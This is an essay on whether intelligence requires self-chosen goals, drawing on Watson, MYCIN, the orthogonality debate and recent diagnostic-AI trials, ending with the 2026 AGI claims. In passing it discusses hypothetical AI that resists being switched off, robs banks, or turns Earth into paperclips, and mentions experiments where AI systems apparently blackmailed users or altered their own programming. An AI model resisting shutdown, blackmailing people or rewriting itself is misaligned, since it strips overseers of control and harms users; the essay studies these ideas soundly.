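Watson was better than people at choosing Daily Double bets that served one particular goal, winning the game. Tesauro and colleagues examined more than 2,200 past episodes and found that contestants bet $2,870 on average on the last Daily Double, but simulations recommended $6,220. This caution lowered contestants' chance of winning by about 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points, while Watson's errors lowered its chance by about 0.25 points per bet.

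Watson's developers chose its goal. In the practice games, its strategy program maximised the chance of finishing first. Before the televised match, the team debated at length how much credit second place should earn, since finishing second would mean beating one of the two best players ever. They settled on half, so the program then maximised the chance of finishing first plus half the chance of finishing second.

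That decision could change Watson's play. Suppose that a large bet gives it a 60% chance of first place and a 10% chance of second, while a small bet gives it 55% and 40%. The large bet scores higher under the original goal, by 0.60 to 0.55, but the small bet scores higher under the new one, by 0.75 to 0.65. The better bet changes because the team values second place differently, even though Watson's knowledge and skill stay the same.

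The team also overruled the program when its advice conflicted with something they cared about. In some positions, the calculation favoured a small bet on the final clue even though Watson was leading. During the first series of practice games, the team replaced this with the standard larger bet, partly because losing by betting too little would have been embarrassing, which the formula did not take into account. They later allowed the small bet if Watson's confidence in the category was unusually low, as it tended to be for Shakespeare and U.S. cities. That low confidence may help explain why Watson bet only $947 on the "U.S. Cities" clue that it answered with "Toronto".

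Watson's subgoals also came from the team. When Watson could choose the next clue, it looked for Daily Doubles, using their positions in past games and the squares already uncovered. It did this skilfully, but people had discovered that the subgoal was worth pursuing. Tesauro and colleagues had compared it in simulations with three others: keeping control of the board, learning what kind of answer a category required, and winning as much money as possible on the next clue. Finding the Daily Doubles mattered most by far.

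### Levels of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems by the complexity of their goals as well as by generality. They compare a complex goal to a large maze, with many steps, many choices at each junction and sometimes several things to do at once. Having to satisfy several criteria, or to avoid certain side effects, also makes a goal more complex. They define six levels:

| Level | What the system can do |
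|---|---|
| 0 | It pursues no goal |
| 1 | It pursues one goal fairly directly |
| 2 | It pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions |
| 3 | It breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
| 4 | It balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult in themselves |
| 5 | It does all of this, generates its own goal structures without limit and interprets vague objectives |

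They put AlphaGo on level 2 because everything it does serves the single goal of winning at Go. They put ChatGPT-3.5 on level 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and Waymo's self-driving car on level 4. The car has to balance safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route and obeys traffic rules.

By these definitions, Watson belongs on level 2 with AlphaGo, or perhaps on level 3, since it split some clues into parts and searched for Daily Doubles. MYCIN seems to reach level 3 because it broke the choice of treatment into subgoals. But if level 3 requires a system to work out its own subgoals, MYCIN drops to level 2 or even level 1. A physician is on at least level 4. She also interprets vague objectives, such as a family's request to do whatever is best for their mother, which is a level 5 ability. However, no human generates goals "without limit", so whether she fully qualifies for level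 5 depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

MYCIN may therefore rank above Watson in goal complexity, although Watson answered questions on thousands of subjects and MYCIN covered only infections. A self-driving car also has complex goals but can do little except drive. Goal complexity is a poor guide to generality, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are right to measure the two separately.

Level 5 also combines interpreting vague requests with setting goals, but a system could do the first very well without ever setting a goal of its own. Interpreting requests well is more useful for most of the work people want from AI. It also seems more closely connected with intelligence, because it requires knowing what people usually want and why.

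### Goertzel's formula

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence builds one reward into each environment, so it does not separate the place where an agent acts from the goal it pursues there. Goertzel separated them in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He defined the "pragmatic general intelligence" of an agent π as:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V<sub>μ,g,T</sub><sup>π</sup>

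- ν(μ) is the weight of an environment μ.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal g in that environment. Reducing a fever might have a high weight in a hospital and none in a chess club.
- V is how well the agent can be expected to achieve the goal in that environment over a period of time T.

The sum covers every combination of environment, goal and period. Goertzel calls the measure pragmatic because its weights can reflect the situations and goals that matter in practice. Legg and Hutter instead fix the weights by complexity.

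A hospital ward might be a single environment with three goals: choosing antibiotics, replacing lost fluid and relieving pain. A program might score 0.9 on antibiotics and 0 on the other two, while a physician scores 0.7 on all three.

| Weights for antibiotics, fluid and pain | Program | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

A system with one goal usually scores low because it gets no credit for the others. But it can outscore a more versatile agent if its goal has most of the weight, as in the second row. Few people would conclude that the program had more general intelligence than the physician. Goertzel therefore measures "intellectual breadth" separately, by how widely an agent's success is spread over different combinations of goal and environment. A system that succeeds at only one combination has no breadth, however high its other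 score is.

An agent's score under this formula doesn't depend on whether it chose its own goals, so a program that achieved every goal its users assigned would get the highest possible score. The definition that Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer also depends on how many goals a system can achieve and in how many settings, and it doesn't specify where the goals come from either.

### Serving a goal and reflecting on it

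Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that general intelligence includes more than achieving given goals. They examine a well-known argument that superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human ability in almost every field, could destroy humanity. One premise is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent system might have making paperclips as its only final goal, and might turn the whole Earth into them.

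Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. But superintelligence is supposed to exceed human abilities in general, and these include reflecting on goals and revising them. If a superintelligent system could do this too, it might decide that making paperclips does not justify destroying a planet.

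They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier may be very good at carrying out orders, but his problem is always to fight and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is to enjoy the game together, and let the child win. A chess program cannot reconsider its goal in this way.

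Müller and Cannon challenge defenders of the orthogonality thesis with an imaginary, vastly improved program for playing Go. In the usual scenarios, such a program would realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent with money from a bank robbery. To reach these conclusions, it has to think about much more than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also reach the thought that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

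Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would rarely change that goal because it can only judge alternatives by the goal it already has. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to. It would usually keep its present goal because that leads to more paperclips.

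An AI may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures a paperclip-making AI and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the captive adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the captive agrees, its captor will create and preserve a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Changing the goal now produces more paperclips, so the captive changes it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, distinguishes two versions of the thesis to account for such cases. In the strong version, nearly any level of intelligence and any final goal can go together in every environment. The weak version requires only that they can go together in at least one environment. Häggström's example contradicts the strong version, because the captive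 cannot keep its original goal in its environment.

Häggström also explains why a very intelligent system might never conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Intelligence involves avoiding false beliefs as well as finding true ones, so a more intelligent system should be less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" for the Go program, then the claim about promises is false for it, and rejecting that claim is not a failure of intelligence. This reply assumes that no moral truths hold regardless of an agent's goals. Häggström acknowledges that the question of whether such truths exist leaves part of the dispute unsettled.

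He has a good answer to Müller and Cannon's examples. The general gives up a battle but still wants to win the war, and the adult gives up winning to have a pleasant afternoon. Even the physician who turns from cure to comfort may have wanted what was best for her patient all along. Each revises a subgoal when it no longer serves a broader goal, which is a kind of instrumental reasoning.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip-maker could not see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a system that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. But if someone can always explain an apparent change of goal by finding a deeper goal behind it, very little that a person or machine does could count as evidence against his position. Human goals are also often too vague for anyone to say whether the deepest one has changed.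 The physician, for example, may never have had an exact idea of what was best for her patient until the two of them discussed it.

The disagreement matters less for MYCIN and Watson than it first appears, because both lacked an ability that Häggström and his opponents agree a system with human abilities in every domain would have. Such a system could consider whether its goals were good, even if it then kept them. MYCIN could not represent the question of whether an infection was worth treating in a dying patient, and Watson could not evaluate whether second place was worth anything.

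*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another reason not to separate intelligence from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is plausible for living things, and a program's knowledge can also contain values. For example, MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to a dangerous bacterium in patients with burns. But those values belonged to the physicians who supplied the rules, so a system can contain values without having chosen them.

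### When a system has a goal at all

People who say that intelligence requires goals may mean that a system must have goals, choose them, or be able to serve many different ones. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes goal-directed behaviour as an ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. A single rating for all three could obscure the difference between Watson, which achieved its objective extremely well, and a person who forms new objectives every day and achieves none of them.

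A system may not need much to have a goal. Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict what a system will do from the laws of physics or from knowledge of how it was designed. We can also take what he called the *intentional stance*, which means treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires and expecting it to act sensibly on them. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often do so by assuming that the computer wants to win. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

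The intentional stance is useful for Watson because someone who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will bet more when it is confident and less when it has a safe lead. The stance does not make every object an agent, since saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what people already know about lecterns.

The stance helps to identify MYCIN's goal. An observer who assumed that MYCIN wanted to save the patient's life would predict most of its advice on meningitis correctly, but would be wrong about cholera. Assuming instead that it wanted to find drugs effective against the organisms it had identified would give the right predictions in both cases, which shows how limited its goal was.

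Dennett applied the intentional stance even to a thermostat, so having a goal in his sense cannot be enough for general intelligence. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo sets a more demanding standard in *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022), where he characterises intelligence by features of a system's behaviour, such as how flexible and goal-directed it is, rather than by a particular internal mechanism. These features come in degrees. A thermostat's behaviour serves a goal but has almost no flexibility. MYCIN was somewhat more flexible because it varied its questions and recommendations from patient to patient, and a physician is far more flexible still.

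Under this kind of approach, intelligence involves goals, but a system does not have to choose them. One difficulty is that an observer still has to decide what the system's goal is before judging whether its behaviour serves that goal flexibly.

### A machine that answers everything and starts nothing

One way to test whether intelligence requires self-chosen goals is to imagine a machine that can answer any question but acts only when asked. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a system that only answers questions an "oracle". He mainly asks whether restricting a powerful AI to answering questions would make it safer, but he also thinks an oracle that could answer ordinary-language questions on any subject would be about as hard to build as general AI. To answer well, it would have to understand what people meant and know a great deal about the world.

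Suppose a hospital has such an oracle. It can diagnose any patient, explain its reasons, plan a treatment and say how its advice would change if one detail were different. It can also discuss whether a patient would be better off without further treatment. Yet if a patient gets worse during the night, it says nothing until somebody asks about him, whereas a night nurse with far less medical knowledge would notice and act.

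The nurse has something the oracle lacks, but it may not be intelligence. An engineer could write a short program that sends the oracle the latest readings every minute and asks whether anyone should do anything. The combined system would notice the patient's decline and raise the alarm. The program is hardly more intelligent than an alarm clock, so it is difficult to believe that adding it would make an unintelligent system intelligent. The oracle could already recognise what mattered and only needed something to prompt it.

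A system that starts nothing on its own can still have subgoals. To explain an unknown disease, the oracle might first have to work out which facts would distinguish between several possible causes. Bostrom warned that a powerful search for a solution can find methods nobody expected. In one experiment he describes, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit achieved this by working as a radio receiver and picking up signals from nearby computers.

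In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current AI systems were already generally intelligent. They considered the objection that language models lack agency. According to the quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accepted that the models of the time did not form independent goals or act unprompted as humans do, and that even coding agents typically started work only when a user gave them a task. But they denied that this counted against intelligence, and compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked.

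Will Conner, a reader who commented on the Daily Nous article, found this reply much too quick. He thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. He also complained that some of the comment's other examples, such as a disembodied alien that communicates by radio, show at most that something is intelligent, not that it has the *general* intelligence at issue.

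Conner is right that a comparison with Delphi is a weak argument by itself, because anyone who thinks general intelligence requires agency will deny that such an oracle has it. The hospital case gives a better reason to side with Chen and his colleagues on this point. Conner's list also combines different abilities. Adapting to an unfamiliar situation often requires new subgoals, and an oracle that could not work them out would fail to answer many questions, but it could do this without deciding for itself when to begin or what to care about most.

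Another reader asked about experiments in which AI systems had apparently tried to blackmail their users or change their own programming. If a system did pursue something its users had not requested, that would be a reason to ascribe a goal to it, at least in Dennett's sense. But the system need not have chosen the goal after reflection, since training could have produced it unintentionally. The system also need not have a wide range of abilities, because even a very narrow program can pursue an unwanted goal.

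The defence of the oracle works only for a machine that can answer nearly every kind of question. Chen and his colleagues still have to show that language models come close enough to that, and the models' lack of initiative does not settle the matter either way. MYCIN and Watson fell far short. The main obstacle was that they could serve so few of the goals people might have given them, rather than that they waited for people to start them. MYCIN could have offered only advice about antibiotics to a physician who wanted help making a dying patient comfortable.

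## Specialist and general-purpose systems that diagnose today

A general-purpose language model can suggest a diagnosis and also discuss how to keep a dying patient comfortable, which MYCIN could not do. Some diagnostic systems are even narrower than MYCIN, such as a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays but cannot recommend a drug for it. Narrow and general-purpose systems can both match specialist doctors on some tests, so a good diagnostic score is not enough to tell which kind of system produced it.

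### Classifiers trained for one kind of scan

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each label its builders have chosen, such as "pneumonia". The builders collect scans that already have labels, often taken from radiologists' reports, and adjust the program until its probabilities fit the labels, rather than writing rules about what pneumonia looks like.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with a convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of simple calculations. Theirs had about 7 million adjustable numbers. It had already learned to sort ordinary photographs by the animals and objects in them, which gave it a useful starting point. Training on X-rays then repeated three steps:

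1. The network receives a scan, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and returns a probability of pneumonia.
2. The training software compares this probability with the label.
3. It changes the network's numbers slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a higher probability of pneumonia to a randomly chosen scan with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

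One likely reason is that the network could identify which hospital a scan came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans. A rule that ranked scans only by hospital would have scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, it was correct for more than 99.9% of scans from these two institutions. It relied partly on a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, although most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

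To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of all scans showed pneumonia but the two hospitals had different shares of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate in training scans (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUC on new patients from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the difference between the hospitals grew, the network did better on new patients from the same hospitals, which is the usual test, and worse on patients in Indiana. A developer who ran only the usual test would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 scans there had the pneumonia label. Networks trained at only one hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

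A radiologist who changes hospitals also sees unfamiliar markers, but she knows they are not part of the patient. The network had learned only the correlation between markers and labels. Like MYCIN's advice on cholera, its output looks the same whether or not the case is within its competence.

Accuracy can also fall over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 on its original test set to 0.67 on a larger, more recent one. The researchers examined whether changes in patients' age, immunisation and severity of illness caused the drop, and concluded that the model may not generalise well.

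Other classifiers generalize better across hospitals. Zech and colleagues cite one for eye disease that had AUCs between 0.889 and 0.983 in other hospital systems, although its agreement with human experts varied from 66% to 91%. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI read chest X-rays better than radiologists did, even when the radiologists had the AI's help. Such a system is still narrow because, like a pocket calculator, it does only one kind of task.

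### Why a language model can diagnose

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. According to Michigan Public (2026), this text covers much of the internet. It includes medical articles, published cases and patients' descriptions of their own illnesses. Suppose a case report describes a boy with great thirst, frequent urination and rapid weight loss, and continues "The diagnosis was". A model that has learned the link between these symptoms and diabetes will predict the next word better than one that has not.

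Training adjusts the model to improve such predictions, so it acquires medical knowledge along with knowledge of law, cookery and whatever else people write about. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Nobody has to write a rule that cholera patients need fluids, because most texts about treating cholera mention it. This removes the particular gap McCarthy found in MYCIN. It doesn't show whether the model reaches a diagnosis by matching a patient to similar descriptions or by working out what a disease would do to the body.

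GPT-4, a general-purpose model, has outscored a model tuned for medicine on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing examinations. Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. In the 2023 paper *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, a Microsoft team led by Harsha Nori reported that GPT-4 reached 90.2% without such tuning when the team showed it similar worked questions, had it reason step by step and combined several of its answers.

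Newer general-purpose models score so high on medical examinations that a version specialized for medicine could do only slightly better. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. All but Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly worse on questions with images, so a model can be good with medical text without being equally good with medical images.

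Researchers still build specialised models, especially where ordinary text may contain few examples. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which such a model assists physicians in paediatrics, internal medicine and neurology. The researchers planned for at least 35 physicians in each group, enough to detect a difference of 16 percentage points. Such a trial can show whether the model helps physicians, but researchers would also have to compare it with an equally recent general-purpose model to find out what the specialised training contributed.

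### Choosing the questions and tests

Exam questions supply facts that a physician would have to collect. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) therefore turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that start with only two or three sentences about a patient. The diagnostician can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

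A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original physicians never ran, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model grades the final diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. The software also adds up the cost, at $300 for each visit plus the price of every test.

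For comparison, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 most recent cases. They could order as many tests as they liked but could not use search engines or other outside sources.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o with simple instructions | 49.3% | $2,745 |
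| o3 with simple instructions | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, economical setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is Microsoft software that has a single model play five physicians, who between them keep a list of likely diseases, choose tests, look for contrary evidence, watch the cost and check for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The model o3, given only simple instructions, attributed his symptoms to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. When o3 was run with MAI-DxO, it considered poisons available in a hospital, which led to a question about hand sanitiser and the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

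The comparison with physicians exaggerates the models' advantage. Seventeen of the 21 physicians worked in primary care and would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and all 21 could normally look things up. The journal also chooses cases for their difficulty. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure how often a system diagnoses a disease the patient does not have.

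The results with simple instructions matter more for the question of generality. o3 investigated diseases from many specialities with about a dozen lines of instructions that contained almost no medicine. By contrast, IBM had to write new components before Watson could attempt medical questions. Memory of the published cases is unlikely to explain o3's result, because most of the 56 recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and accuracy on the recent cases was no lower than on the older ones.

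Nori and colleagues ask whether a diagnostic AI system should be compared with an individual physician or with a hospital's full range of specialists. The choice affects what "human-level" means. No physician has deep knowledge of every speciality, so a model can have broader knowledge than any one physician and still fall short of what a group of specialists can do together.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students graded the answers at each stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model named the right disease more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. But the models did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses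 early on. A score for the final diagnosis can hide this weakness, because a model that starts with a bad list may still succeed if it keeps receiving more facts, whereas in a clinic it might never request them.

### Trials with real patients

Few studies test language models in ordinary care. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies of these models in clinical medicine, of which 1,048 used data from real patients and only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

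In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Google had optimised earlier versions for medical conversation, but this one ran on the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 without medical fine-tuning. The team adapted it through instructions, feedback from clinicians and conversations with simulated patients. During a conversation, AMIE kept a summary of the patient and lists of possible diagnoses and missing information, which it used to choose its next question.

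Each patient exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, while a physician watched and could step in. No conversation had to stop for safety reasons. The clinician seeing the patient, usually a physician but sometimes a nurse practitioner, then received the transcript. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's records.

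AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was among the first three on the list in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's staff without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the staff's plans as more practical and better value for money.

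Most of the staff who returned a survey had been able to read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so the two sides of this comparison were not independent. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement that AMIE might have influenced. AMIE's accuracy remained high for the other 46. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. The study is good evidence that a general-purpose model can take a useful history from real patients with common problems, but weaker evidence that it diagnoses as well as a physician working alone.

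AMIE could not see or examine anyone in Boston. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot study of a version that can hear and see. With sound and video, AMIE scored 70% for perception and examination, and primary care physicians scored 55%. With text alone, the scores were about 43% and 26%. The patients were actors, an automated system did the scoring, and the margins of error were wide.

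The largest of these trials was in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with three years' training provide most of the care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that checked their notes as they typed (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Michigan Public identifies the model behind it as GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days.

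Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. But in a sample of 2,000 visits, officers who had the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

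The outcome is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o diagnoses. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even excellent advice could have prevented only a few failures. The officers were also free to ignore the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged about 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe, but the officers had fully followed the advice in fewer than 20% of cases.

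*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of such a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, reports that physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 visits. The tool also led clinicians to remove all the risk in their original notes in 8.0% of visits, but the harmful recommendations show that a system with extensive medical knowledge can still need supervision.

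### Altered questions and ordinary users

High examination scores could come from medical reasoning or from familiar patterns in the questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, they replaced the correct answer in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", then kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was the only right choice.

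All six models did worse on the altered questions. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* reports that scores fell by about 9% for DeepSeek-R1, 16% for o3-mini and nearly 40% for Llama 3.3-70B. A physician who had worked out the diagnosis should notice that it was missing from the list of answers. A model that relied on recognising a familiar answer would tend to pick one of the wrong ones.

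But the altered questions are probably harder for people too, because people have to rule out every option instead of recognising the right one. The size of the fall in the models' scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much physicians' scores would fall. The two models with the smallest falls were designed to reason at length before answering, so the weakness does not seem to affect all language models equally. The results are stronger evidence that examination scores overstate some models' reasoning than that no model can reason.

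Bean and colleagues examined the gap between what a model can do with a complete description and what it does for an ordinary user. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they would normally use, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

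| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model received the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model talked with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Participants without a language model were significantly more likely to name a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

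Information got lost in both directions between the participants and the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The models mentioned an average of about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were not good at picking out the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

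Users were only partly responsible for these failures. Patients often leave out important facts, and a good physician asks about them. The models had the relevant medical knowledge but did not reliably take the steps needed to apply it. MedQA scores did not predict this problem, since a model could score above 80% on questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Tests with simulated patients also poorly predicted how real people would do.

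The three models were already old when the study appeared. AMIE's instructions made it ask about missing information, and it did much better with patients in Boston than these models did in their study, although the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Some of the failures may therefore be easy to fix. But if people have to write new instructions for each kind of work, that counts at least a little against the model's generality.

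### Narrow use of a general model

AMIE keeps to a patient's complaint because its instructions confine it to that. With different instructions, the model it runs on, Gemini 2.5, could write a letter or explain a contract. The pneumonia network may look similarly narrow to a patient, but no instruction would enable it to ask about a cough. Its builders would have to collect new data and train a different network.

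As a product, AMIE can reasonably be described as a model together with its instructions, a package that does only one job, and a regulator might need to assess that package as a whole. But anyone arguing about general intelligence has to specify whether they mean the package or the model inside it. The two are separable, since Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through their study and kept the rest of AMIE.

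Scores on different tests correlate strongly among language models, so someone who knows that a model does well in law, mathematics and programming should already expect it to pass a medical examination. If the model's other work shows its generality, a good diagnostic score may add little new evidence of general intelligence, because much of that evidence has already been counted.

How strongly a pass suggests that a model can cope with unfamiliar work depends on the test. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a model has a 50% chance of coping well with such work. If a model that copes well has a 95% chance of passing a medical examination and one that doesn't has a 90% chance, a pass raises her estimate only to about 51%. If the test instead requires the model to question patients and choose investigations, and the chances are 80% and 40%, a pass raises her estimate to about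 67%.

Sequential diagnosis and conversations with patients provide more new evidence than examinations do. They require a model to select which information to gather, a skill that is useful in many other jobs. But they don't show that the model can learn an entirely new field, because its training already contained a great deal of medical knowledge, which Chollet would count among the model's priors.

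Diagnosis is also one of the things people do with their general intelligence, so a model that can diagnose is more general than an otherwise identical one that cannot. This is true by definition and requires no inference about hidden abilities, but diagnosis is only one of the many kinds of work people do.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day.

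Huang profits from enthusiasm about AI, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again again* (2026) notes that he had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. His financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make him wrong. The bigger problem is that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a level of evidence, as AGI Society found.

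Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Huang and Nvidia have on other occasions defined AGI as a system that gets top scores on professional certifications and standardised tests in a range of fields. By that definition, results on medical licensing examinations count directly towards AGI, and the claim that AGI has arrived might well be true. But Bean and colleagues showed that such scores can be a poor guide to how well a model works with people.

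OpenAI's definition refers to most economically valuable work, so judging a system by it requires evidence from jobs instead. Staff at the Boston clinic still produced more practical treatment plans than AMIE, although AMIE ran on a much older model than Astra.

AGI Society compared Astra against many proposed tests of general intelligence, from Turing's imitation game to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed components of general intelligence. Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore relevant evidence but cannot settle whether it is generally intelligent.

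AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The same caution applies to diagnosis. No single system achieved all the results described above, since o3 solved the journal cases, Gemini 2.5 questioned patients in Boston and GPT-4o advised clinicians in Kenya.

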